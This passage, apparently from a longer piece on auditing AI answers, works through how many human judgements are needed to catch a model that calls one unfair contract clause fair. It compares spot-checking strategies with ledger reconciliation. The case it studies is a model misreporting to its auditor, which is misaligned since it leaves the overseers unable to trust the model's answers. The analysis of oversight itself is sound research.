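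Smaller selections don't reduce the total work. Suppose the auditor asks whether a random group of ten clauses contains an unfair one. If clause 417 is the only unfair clause and the model answers as if it were fair, 1% of the answers are false, so the auditor needs 100 checks on average to find a false one. Each check takes ten judgements, which makes 1,000 in total. With the large selections, two checks are enough on average, but they also take about 1,000 judgements, as does checking single clauses at random. These totals are consistent with the earlier minimum of 333 judgements.

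To do better, a rewriting would need questions whose answers depend on many clauses but which a person can judge without examining each one. Accountants can check payments in a similar way. One false entry in a ledger of 10,000 payments makes the total differ from the bank's balance, unless another false entry cancels it out, and a single look-up reveals the difference. Nobody has found a comparable figure for whether the clauses of a contract are fair.
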